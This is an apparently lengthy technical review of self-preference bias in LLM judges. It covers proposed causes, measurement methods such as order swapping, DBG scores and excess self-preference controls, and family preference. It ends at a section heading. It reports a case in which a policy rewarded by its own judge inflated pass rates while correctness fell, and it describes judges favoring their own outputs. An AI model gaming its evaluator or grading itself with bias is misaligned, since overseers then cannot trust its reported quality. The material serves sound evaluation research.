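# Countermeasures to self-favoring bias in automated evaluation and reward

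## What it means for a model to favor its own output

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare outputs in place of a human rater. The models that produced those outputs are called candidates. Human raters are slow and expensive, so LLM judges now do much of the grading, and often the judge is itself a candidate or comes from the same developer as one. Since 2023, researchers have reported that judges in this position tend to rate their own text above the text of others, a tendency they call self-preference. They still disagree about its size and cause. Anyone building or auditing a grader needs some view on the cause, because each countermeasure addresses only some causes.

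### How a judge works and where its verdicts go

In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. A developer who asks a language model to reply "1" or "2" can measure how strongly it prefers the first answer by dividing the probability it assigns to "1" by the combined probability of "1" and "2". Many judges favor whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes last. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, therefore showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second gets a score of 0.65. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58%, and Llama 2, a small model from Meta, in 89%, so Llama 2's raw verdicts mostly reflected position.

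In pointwise judging, the judge grades one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 5 or as yes or no. This takes fewer calls than pairwise judging. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls per question, while pointwise judging takes 8. But grades are harder to compare across judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that half a point from a lenient judge and half a point from a severe one mean different things.

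Some of these verdicts are used to rank models. A benchmark sorts the candidates by how often each one wins. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. A bias of a few points is enough to change the order.

Other verdicts are used as preference data. The judge compares two outputs for the same prompt, and training then makes the preferred output more likely and the other less likely.

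The remaining use of a judge is to supply the reward during reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, and the judge's scores determine which of them the next update reinforces. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a simple version as a baseline, in which a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each answer. A "Yes" earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the policy is itself the judge. It compares two attempts at a programming task that both pass all the tests and picks the one with the better debugging behavior.

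A bias in a ranking does limited damage, since someone can rerun the comparison with another judge. Training is different, and a small example shows why. Take a judge that is sound on quality but, between two equally good answers, picks the one that opens by restating the question 55 times in 100, because its own answers open that way. Now let a policy learn from its verdicts. Say that a fifth of the policy's answers open with a restatement at the start, and suppose for simplicity that each round of training multiplies the odds of the habit by 55/45, the ratio of wins to losses. After ten rounds about 65% of the answers carry the restatement, and after twenty about 93%. No answer has become any better. Real training does not follow so neat a rule, but the drift goes the same way whenever nothing else in the reward pushes back. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives a measured case,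 with a Gemma model that earned reward from its own verdicts on school mathematics problems: in one run the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 65% to 81%, while the share of correct answers went from 24.2% to 23.4%. (Three of five runs inflated in this way. The fault was a judge that accepted wrong answers, which need not be self-preference, but the loop is the same.)

### What "self" refers to

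Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models. This is not always bias. When Ansari and colleagues had eight models rank one another's answers to doctors' questions, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also put Opus first. Self-preference is harmful when a judge favors its own answer over a better one. Some of those votes are ordinary errors, because a judge that got a question wrong will often misjudge other models' wrong answers to it too. A stricter measure, excess self-preference, is therefore how much more often a judge picks its own inferior answer than an equally inferior answer by another model.

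Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Researchers usually test it by showing the model some text and asking whether the model wrote it, or which part the model wrote. Self-recognition is separate from favoring one's own output, because a model can prefer its own text without being able to identify it, and could in principle identify its own text and still grade it fairly.

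Family preference is a judge's tendency to favor other models from the same developer's line. Awuni and colleagues studied it with four families, each with a large and a small model, and did not let any judge evaluate its own outputs.

"Self" here refers to the weights that produced the text, the numbers that training sets and that distinguish one model from another. Panickssery and colleagues say explicitly that they use the word in an empirical sense and do not claim that a model has any notion of itself. The judge has no memory of writing the answer. The same weights receive one prompt as author and another as judge, and *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) notes that the model does not behave in exactly the same way in the two roles. If the judge during training is a frozen copy of the starting model, it judges its own text only at the first step.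 After that, the policy's weights have changed, and the text comes from a closely related model.

### Four proposed causes

The oldest explanation for this bias is that the judge recognizes its own style, such as its word choice, formatting or stock opening. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between the judge picking that answer as its own and picking it as the better one. If recognition causes the bias, the remedy is authorship obfuscation, which means altering outputs so that the judge cannot tell who wrote them.

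A judge might also favor its own text because that text is easy for it to predict. A model gives high probability to sentences like its own, and it may grade them higher without inferring who wrote them. Predictability is measured by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable. This would also explain family preference, since sibling models write alike. In the data of Awuni and colleagues, controlling for predictability removed 61% of the same-family effect. Predictability and recognition are hard to separate, but they do not seem to be the same signal. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found signs of a model's own authorship in its activations, the internal values it computes while reading, and for Llama models perplexity alone often did no better than chance at detecting it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*,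 still found self-preference among the outputs most predictable to the judge, though only barely on one of their benchmarks. The natural countermeasure is to use a judge from another family.

Another cause of self-favoring is shared belief. If a model chooses B on a multiple-choice question, then as a judge it will tend to find an argument for B convincing, whoever wrote it. Mahbub and Feng arrived at this explanation when they had judges paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers had the judge's style, and the bias grew. Changing the style cannot remove bias from this cause, but a judge that makes different mistakes or an outside check, such as a human label, can help. Mahbub and Feng doubt that anyone can remove the bias completely, because a judge's verdict always depends on what the judge takes to be correct.

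The last cause is information in the prompt that reveals who wrote the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, attached the words "your own selection" or "another language model" to identical material, and the scores moved up or down with the label. Deleting the label is an easy fix, but evaluators also have to look for less obvious labels, such as a conversation history in which the answer under review appears as the judge's own earlier turn.

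| Proposed cause | What acts on it | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recognizes its own style | Rewriting outputs to hide authorship; a judge that is not a candidate | Deleting names |
| The text is easy for the judge to predict | A judge from a different family | Deleting names; swapping the judge for its sibling |
| The judge shares the answer's beliefs | Judges with different errors; human labels | Deleting names; changing the style |
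| The prompt tells the judge who wrote the text | Deleting names and other marks of authorship | Rewriting the text while the label stays |

Three further measures do not depend on the cause of the bias. A jury, which combines several judges' verdicts by vote or average, dilutes the bias of any one judge. Human labels on a sample of cases show how far the judge's scores are off and allow a correction. Keeping the judge separate from the policy breaks the loop between bias and training. These measures are useful because the cause is rarely known in practice, and there may be more than one. Even with all names hidden, the eight judges tested by Ansari and colleagues placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher, in a list of eight, than the other judges placed the same answers.

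### Recognition and preference in 2024

Recognition was the first of these explanations to get a direct test. Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize them. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one from another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. All three models leaned toward their own summaries, most of all against the human ones. When two models judged each other's summaries, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1, which would not happen if both had been tracking the same quality. All three scored above 50% on the authorship question, and GPT-4 reached 73.5%, but Llama 2 could tell its own summaries only from the human ones.

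To test whether recognition drives preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify the true author of summaries of 500 articles. This raised recognition accuracy above 90%. When they asked the quality question again, preference had changed roughly linearly with recognition, and the link held when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. These copies showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. The researchers also checked whether training had improved the summaries, since preferring better summaries would not be bias. The new summaries were no better, scoring 0.46 on average against the old ones, slightly worse than even.

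Panickssery and colleagues claim only initial evidence that recognizing its own output causes a model to prefer it, and that caution seems right. The models answer both the quality question and the authorship question with "1" or "2", so a model that has just been trained to identify its own summary may keep choosing it when the question changes. Training on authorship also made the models more confident in their pairwise answers, which by itself pushes scores away from the middle. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no independent measure of which summary was better.

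Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, got a different result in the same year. They adapted the security questions that banks ask customers. Ten models, among them Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, each wrote 500 questions meant to reveal which model was answering. All ten then answered a sample of these without being told the purpose. The team discarded answers that named a model or a company, then had each model pick its own answer from sets of two, three or five, more than 45,000 times per model. No model recognized itself consistently. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over that of Opus only 30% of the time, and every model favored the ten models' answers in roughly the same order. The pattern held when the team asked "which do you prefer" instead of "which is yours". Some of the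 successes came from a model's typical phrasing. Among answers of at most 100 words, Opus identified its own 62% of the time when the text was plain and 82% of the time when it began with one of Opus's typical preambles.

In both studies, models' judgments of which text was their own were linked to their judgments of which was better, but the two groups explain the link differently. Panickssery and colleagues hold that a model prefers a text because it recognizes it as its own, while Davidson and colleagues hold that a model asked to identify its own text picks the one it thinks is best. The second explanation fits some of the 2024 summary data fairly well. Llama 2, the weakest of the three models, failed to tell its summaries from those of the two stronger models, as expected if it was picking the better text. The explanation fits the retrained models less well, since they had learned from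 true authorship. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may be due to the summarization task, the smaller set of models or the short, uniform outputs.

Later results on recognition are mixed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites a finding that the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognized its own text across several tasks, while the base version, without chat training, did poorly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten newer models which of the ten had written a passage. Their accuracy was close to chance, and most rarely claimed any text as their own. Findings on preference have changed more. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reran the summarization test with another model's equally inferior summary as a control, and found that the excess self-preference of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was below zero, on samples of 59 to 173 cases.

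## Measuring the bias before correcting it

Before correcting a judge, an evaluator needs a measurement that separates self-preference from ordinary bad judging. Roytburg and colleagues added a control to the GPT-4 test for this purpose. Measurement starts with the order in which the judge sees the answers, because a mistake there makes every later number unreliable.

### Ask for each verdict twice

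Querying every pair in both orders keeps position bias from being mistaken for self-preference. This doubles the number of queries, but recent judges still need it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 2,391 answer pairs with expert human verdicts. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of Qwen's verdicts even though each answer appeared in both positions. Before running the newest models, they predicted that three reasoning models would stay below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a gap of 0.094.

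A judge's bias score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its bias on another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs from SummEval, a collection of news summaries, on which swapping the order changed Haiku's verdict. Haiku picked whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini scored an unremarkable 0.047 on MT-Bench, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that it contradicted itself after the swap on 78.7% of pairs from WP-Bench.

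Repeating a query with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always answers "A" gives the same verdict every time. When Norman and colleagues reran Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both gave almost identical verdicts (reliability above 0.95), yet both had position biases above 0.10.

Once the judge has compared each pair in both orders, the evaluator has to combine the two verdicts, and the method can affect the measured bias. The usual method is to average the judge's probabilities over the two orders, but many commercial models do not expose them. For three such models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) instead counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. More than 45% of pairs became ties. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its own answer in both orders in 51.8% of pairs and its opponent's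 in 1.8%, so it won 96.6% of the remaining pairs, against 88.0% according to a panel of outside judges. This gap is not clear evidence of self-preference, because the 96.6% covers only the pairs on which the model gave the same verdict in both orders, and those are probably the easy ones.

Two orders are not enough to measure position bias when a judge ranks a long list. Ansari and colleagues showed their judges eight answers at once, which can be arranged in 40,320 orders. They shuffled the list for every judge and question, estimated how much each position moved an answer from the rank the judge usually gave the model that wrote it, and subtracted that shift.

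Swapping cancels the effect of position on the average, but it does not turn a bad judge into a good one. A judge that always picks the second answer gives every answer in every pair an average of exactly one half. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found something similar for rubrics, where the order in question is that of the listed scores. Rotating the scores through all positions evened out the bias by construction, but it detectably improved agreement with human ratings in only 8 of 12 comparisons. (It never made agreement worse.)

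### A high win rate may be deserved

After controlling for position, the obvious statistic is how often the judge picks its own answer. This rate alone doesn't show bias, since a strong model may deserve its wins. Chen and colleagues give an example from AlpacaEval, where Qwen2.5-72B faced Llama 3.1 70B. As judge, Qwen gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins, while Llama gave them 50.0% and a panel of outside judges gave them 54.5%. Measured against the panel, Qwen if anything slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama alone would suggest that it favored them.

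Raw score differences have the same defect. In experiments by Chae and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of others and Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences in the material.

Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the win rate that the answers deserve. For open-ended tasks, they estimate it with a panel of three strong models that are not under test (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), which they call gold judges. The result is the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge.

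The DBG score is based on a standard model of paired comparisons. Let δ be the true quality gap between the judge's answer and its opponent's, and let b be the judge's bias toward its own answer. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick that answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) over all questions, and it is roughly proportional to b when b is small.

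The proportion depends on the opponent, though, because the S-curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A bias of 0.4 raises the chance that the judge picks its own answer from 50% to about 60% when the two answers are equally good, but only from 95.3% to 96.8% when the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3). A judge tested only against much weaker or much stronger models will therefore look fairer than it is, and DBG scores from different opponents are not comparable.

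### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

A single net figure also hides two different errors. The judge may vote for its own answer when it was worse, and it may vote against its own answer when it was better. Roytburg and colleagues separate them. Let A be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really was better. Let R be the average probability that the judge gives its own answer on those questions, and U the average probability that it gives its own answer on the questions where it was worse. The raw self-win rate is then A × R + (1 − A) × U, and subtracting the deserved rate A gives

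Bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − R).

The first product is the unearned credit and the other is the unrecognized merit.

Suppose a judge answers 200 questions and its answer is better than the opponent's on 140 of them, so A = 0.7. It gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 on those 140 and 0.5 on the other 60. Its raw self-win rate is 0.71, only 0.01 above what it deserves. But its unearned credit is 0.15 and its unrecognized merit is 0.14. Because these errors nearly cancel, the net figure makes the judge look almost perfect, even though it does no better than chance on the questions it lost.

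The split also explains how a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones can get a high DBG score without favoring its own text. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of many sizes against Llama 3.1 70B and found a DBG score of 41.7% for the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1% for the one with 14 billion. They concluded that larger models are fairer and that evaluators should use them. But random voting could produce nearly the same score as the smallest model's. If that model's answers deserve to win about 8% of the time and it votes at random, its unearned credit is 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46 and its unrecognized merit is 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the formula gives a "bias" of 42%.

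### Another model's wrong answer as a control

U, the credit a judge gives its own inferior answers, is the quantity to watch, but part of it is ordinary error on questions the judge finds hard. To remove that part, Roytburg and colleagues take each question on which the judge lost to an opponent and look for other models that lost to the same opponent on that question. They ask the judge to compare each of those models' answers with the opponent's, again in both orders. The excess self-preference is the rate at which the judge picks its own inferior answer minus the rate at which it picks the other models' answers. They calculate this for each question, then run a paired t-test to check whether the average difference could be due to chance.

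The clearest example is Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems with known answers. On problems that it got wrong and the opponent got right, it picked its own wrong answer 54.1% of the time. The control leaves 20.0 points of that, which means it picked other models' wrong answers 34.1% of the time. Most of the apparent self-preference was therefore a failure to detect that the answer was wrong.

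That result is based on 20 wrong answers, because the model rarely failed, and it varies widely with the opponent. Against Mistral 7B, the judge picked its own wrong answer 99.6% of the time, but it also picked other models' wrong answers 94.7% of the time, perhaps because of how Mistral presents its solutions. Against GPT-3.5, the rates were 96.5% and 57.7%, a difference of 38.8 points. Anyone who reports a single figure for a judge should name the opponents.

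Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. The judges behind this average differed greatly, as a selection of the results shows. The rates are percentages, and the third column of figures is the first minus the second.

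| Judge and task | Picks its own inferior answer | Picks another model's inferior answer | Excess self-preference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, programming (MBPP+) | 25.8 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
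| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics (MATH500) | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |

Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers that Chen and colleagues had released and found that the small Qwen model treats its own inferior answers exactly as it treats anyone else's (bottom row). The larger models that had looked fair still show an excess on AlpacaEval, of 9.2 points at 14 billion parameters and 11.9 at 32 billion. On this evidence, using a larger judge improves accuracy but does not reduce self-preference.

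The effect is weakest in mathematics, where only 2 of 11 judges kept a significant excess. Seven of 11 did on MMLU and 7 of 11 in programming, but the programming excess never passes 10.3 points, and for one judge it is a significant 1.0, too small to matter for most uses. All three judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested on translation kept an excess of 3 to 8 points, and the same three kept 9 to 12 points on truthfulness questions. The Qwen2.5 models show the effect most consistently. In programming, the 72-billion version had one of the lowest raw rates of any judge and the highest excess, so sorting judges by raw rate would have put the one with the largest excess near the bottom of the list.

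The control is incomplete because two answers can both be worse than the opponent's without being equally bad. This matters for the GPT-4 result on summaries, where the excess was around −20 points. The comparison summaries came from models including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1, both much newer than GPT-4, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's losing ones. In the method's favor, the win rates of the judges and their stand-ins correlate at 0.85 across the datasets.

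Roytburg and colleagues also tried stricter stand-ins. In one check, they kept only answers that made the same mistake as the judge. If a judge favored answers only because they matched its beliefs, the excess would vanish. Averaged over mathematics, programming and MMLU, it fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, stayed near 12 for the 32-billion-parameter version, and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. They consider the results consistent across strategies, which holds for the two large Qwen models, but several smaller effects changed sign, and an excess of three or four points probably deserves little weight.

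### Pairs of equal quality

The control requires wrong answers from the judge, and a strong judge gives few. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) instead uses pairs of equally good answers, where a fair judge has no reason to favor its own. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the researchers averaged the scores. They counted two answers to the same question as equal if their averages were within 0.25 points, the smallest step on the scale.

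Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equal answers by others, in both orders. Yang and colleagues count a self-vote only if the model picks its own answer both times. For the baseline, the same model judges equal answers by two other models. The researchers name one of those two models as the target in advance and count how often the judge picks the target's answer both times. The bias is the self-vote rate minus the baseline rate.

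Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias toward its own answers, choosing them in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4% (a bias of +0.307). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, choosing them in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2% (−0.229). Eight of the 20 models favored themselves, nine disfavored themselves, and three had a bias near zero. When the definition of "equal" varied from identical scores to a gap of 0.75, LongCat's bias ranged from 0.27 to 0.34 and Claude's from −0.20 to −0.23.

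A judge's capability did not predict its fairness. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias score of +0.024, but its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a score of +0.226, so a routine upgrade of the judge can bring the bias back.

A judge's measured bias can be near zero because it rarely registers a vote at all. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, has a bias of −0.001, the closest to zero of all twenty models. But its self-vote rate and baseline are both only 0.007, because it almost never gives the same verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. Yang and colleagues guard against this with a separate test, in which each judge has to pick the better answer in 100 pairs whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points. Llama 3.2 3B got 51% right, which is about chance.

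Seven of the 20 models fell short of the required 80%. Of the 13 that passed, six favored themselves, five disfavored themselves and two had a bias near zero. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are among the nine models with a negative bias, but they scored only 55% and 51%. They chose their own answers in both orders less than 1% of the time and rarely stuck to a verdict on other models' answers, so their negative bias means little. The prompt may have hampered them, since it demands a single letter and no explanation.

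Under Yang and colleagues' own definition, subtracting the baseline cannot remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although they say it does. The baseline includes every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer once as the target. If the judge's verdict on a pair is consistent, one of the two wins whatever the judge's taste, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. LongCat's baseline of 43.4% therefore means that it was consistent on about 87% of these pairs, but does not measure its taste. A judge that always writes the longer answer and always picks the longer one would have a baseline of 0.5, a self-vote rate of 1 and a measured bias of +0.5, although it would vote the same way for any long answer by anyone. Subtracting the baseline does remove the effect of indecision. To detect taste, an evaluator has to check whether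 other judges like the same answer as much, as Ansari and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues do in their comparisons.

The two approaches can also give conflicting results for the same judge. On AlpacaEval questions, Llama 3.1 8B has an excess of 6.8 points in its own favor according to Roytburg and colleagues, and a bias of −0.060 according to Yang and colleagues. The two studies used different opponents, prompts and ways of combining the two orders. They also used different kinds of pairs, with inferior answers in one study and equal ones in the other. Neither figure is large, but a team choosing a judge should still measure the bias on its own task with its own prompt before relying on a published ranking.

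### When other models decide what is better

All of these measures require knowing which answer was better, or that neither was. A program can check this for mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. For advice, essays, translations and summaries, other language models make the judgment. Yang and colleagues use two of them for every pair, Chen and colleagues use a panel of three, and Roytburg and colleagues use the same panel for open-ended tasks and GPT-5 for summaries.

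Chen and colleagues checked these labels against people by having annotators compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The gold judges gave the larger model 66% of the wins and the annotators gave it 63%, but the judges and annotators agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. Raters voting independently with those win rates would agree on about 54. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.43. Norman and colleagues warn about this gap between raw agreement and kappa, noting that on MT-Bench a judge that matches the human label 85% of the time has a kappa of only about 0.48.

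Yang and colleagues had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and the automatic labels agreed with the experts on 79.8% of pairs. This is a respectable result, because the researchers deliberately picked hard cases and the experts' agreement with one another was only moderate to good (0.64 on a similar scale). However, on about half of all answers, the two models that supply the scores differed by more than 0.25 points, the margin within which two answers count as equal.

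Wrong labels can make a judge look biased when it isn't. Suppose the panel labels 100 comparisons as losses for a judge, but the judge's answer was really the better one in 20 of them. The judge gives its own answer 90% on those 20, correctly, and 30% on the 80 real losses. Its measured U is 42%, and 12 of those points come from the panel's mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues' control removes some of this error because the panel will mislabel other models' answers too, but only to the extent that it mislabels them as often as the judge's.

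If a panel of models likes one candidate's style more than people do, it will score that candidate's answers too high. Other candidates' answers with the same scores are then actually better, and a fair judge will prefer them. This could explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias score of −0.229. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the model over-corrects, but their data do not separate the two explanations. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both favored their own answers, as did the other six judges. Yang and colleagues meant to keep the scoring models' families out of the test, but the tested models include two from the Gemma family, which comes from Google, as does Gemini.

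Researchers accept the weaknesses of model labels because human labels cost much more. Yang and colleagues spent $77.81 on scoring 2,000 answers and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Roytburg and colleagues recommend human labels for future work on subjective tasks. A reasonable compromise is to audit the judge first on a task that a program can check, then use model labels for the open-ended task and have people label a sample of it. If the judge shows clear excess self-preference on both tasks, the labels are unlikely to be the cause.

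### What to record before trying a fix

Before changing anything, the evaluator should save the exact version of the judge, the prompt, the opponents, and the verdict for each presentation order. With only averages, the evaluator cannot tell later whether a fix reduced self-preference or only made the judge less sensitive to position. The evaluator should also record the share of verdicts that changed with the order and the judge's score on pairs with an obvious winner. A judge that fails the obvious pairs should be replaced, not measured for bias.

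The numbers from the split come next: how many questions the judge won and lost, R for the wins, U for the losses, and the rate at which it picks other models' inferior answers to the questions it lost. The reliability of the other numbers depends on the number of losses. With only 20, as for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, even a large change after a fix may be noise, so it is better to add questions first. The number of extra queries is manageable. If a judge lost 60 questions and the evaluator finds three other models that lost each one, the control takes 360 calls, on top of the 120 for the judge's own answers.

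The control rate matters most when judging claims that a fix worked, because reported reductions usually refer to the raw rate. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, against a control rate of 34.1%. Eliminating its self-preference would lower the raw rate to 34.1%, a reduction of 37%. But a fix that only made the judge better at spotting wrong answers could lower both rates by 20 points, to 34.1% and 14.1%. The raw rate would again fall by 37%, while the excess over the control would still be 20 points. Telling the two outcomes apart requires measuring the control rate again after the fix.

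Percentage reductions from different studies are hard to compare when the studies measure bias differently. Yang and colleagues report that having the judge compare answers criterion by criterion cut the bias by 31.5% on average, but they had already subtracted a baseline from that bias, so the figure isn't directly comparable to a 31.5% cut in a raw rate.

A fix can also lower the raw rate by making the judge worse. Llama 3.3 70B picked its own inferior answers 65.4% of the time on MMLU. If a new prompt confused it so badly that it voted at random, the rate would drop to 50%, which could be reported as a 24% reduction in self-preference. R should be recorded too, because it would also drop to 50% and reveal the damage.

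## Choosing a judge from a different model family

The simplest countermeasure is never to let a model grade itself, but this is not enough if the judge also favors other models from its own family, as many do. Public leaderboards such as AlpacaEval 2.0 exclude the judge from the ranking on the assumption that this solves the problem, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

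### Four families judge one another

Awuni and colleagues studied family preference in four open-weight model families, whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge scored its own text. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. Four families make six pairs, so there were 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. If a judge named different winners in the two orders, each answer got half a point. They excluded a fifth family, Falcon, under a rule fixed beforehand because its judge called a tie 88.5% of the time.

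In the table, support is the average share of points that a candidate family won, so 0.5 is an even split. The last two columns show a family's bias, calculated in two ways from the same verdicts.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Bias, comparing candidates under one judge | Bias, comparing judges on one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
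| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | about 0.06 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | about 0.06 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The obvious test is whether a judge supports its own family more than the other candidates. Each comparison is worth one point, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families 0.460 on average, a difference of 0.160, so it looks strongly biased. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501 on average, a difference of −0.004, so it looks fair.

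Qwen's answers scored well with every judge and Yi's scored badly with every judge, so even a fair Qwen judge would have scored Qwen's answers above the others. To remove this effect, Awuni and colleagues compare the scores that different judges give the same candidate. Qwen's answers got 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the rest, a difference of 0.076. Yi's answers got 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the rest, also a difference of 0.076. The two judges are therefore equally biased toward their own model's answers. Comparing the scores one judge gives to different candidates hid this because it counted answer quality as bias.

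A judge's support for a candidate family can be written as 0.5 + b + γ, where b is how far the whole panel's support for the family's answers is above or below average, and γ is the extra support from this particular judge. By definition, b sums to zero over the candidates, and γ sums to zero over the candidates for each judge and over the judges for each candidate. Comparing candidates under one judge then gives 4/3 × (b + γ). Comparing judges on one candidate gives 4/3 × γ, because all the judges read the same answers and b cancels. For Qwen, b is 0.063 and γ is 0.057, so the first comparison gives 0.084 + 0.076 = 0.160. For Yi, γ is also 0.057 but b is −0.060, so the same comparison gives −0.080 + 0.076 = −0.004.

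The lifts range from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and average 6.7, and all four are statistically significant. They slightly overstate each judge's bias, because the other judges' favoritism affects the comparison. When the Gemma judge favors Gemma over Llama, for example, it lowers the average support for Llama against which the Llama judge is compared. If each judge adds a fixed bonus to its own family and is neutral between two other families, the published lifts correspond to bonuses of about 7 points for Gemma, 6 for Qwen and Yi, and only a little over 1 for Llama. The other 2 points of Llama's lift then come from the favoritism of the other three judges. Under this assumption, the study shows clear family preference in three families and little or none in Llama.

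The average lift is consistently positive, but its size varies. When the smaller model of each family judged a subset of the prompts at full numerical precision, the average lift was 6.6 points. Across 72 variations of the analysis, it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and without the Qwen judge it fell to 3.7. Position bias also hides some of the preference, because the judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and every reversed pair counts as a tie. The lift is 21.1 points on the consistent pairs alone, but this is not a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear much more often than others.

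### Are the relatives' answers better, or only more predictable?

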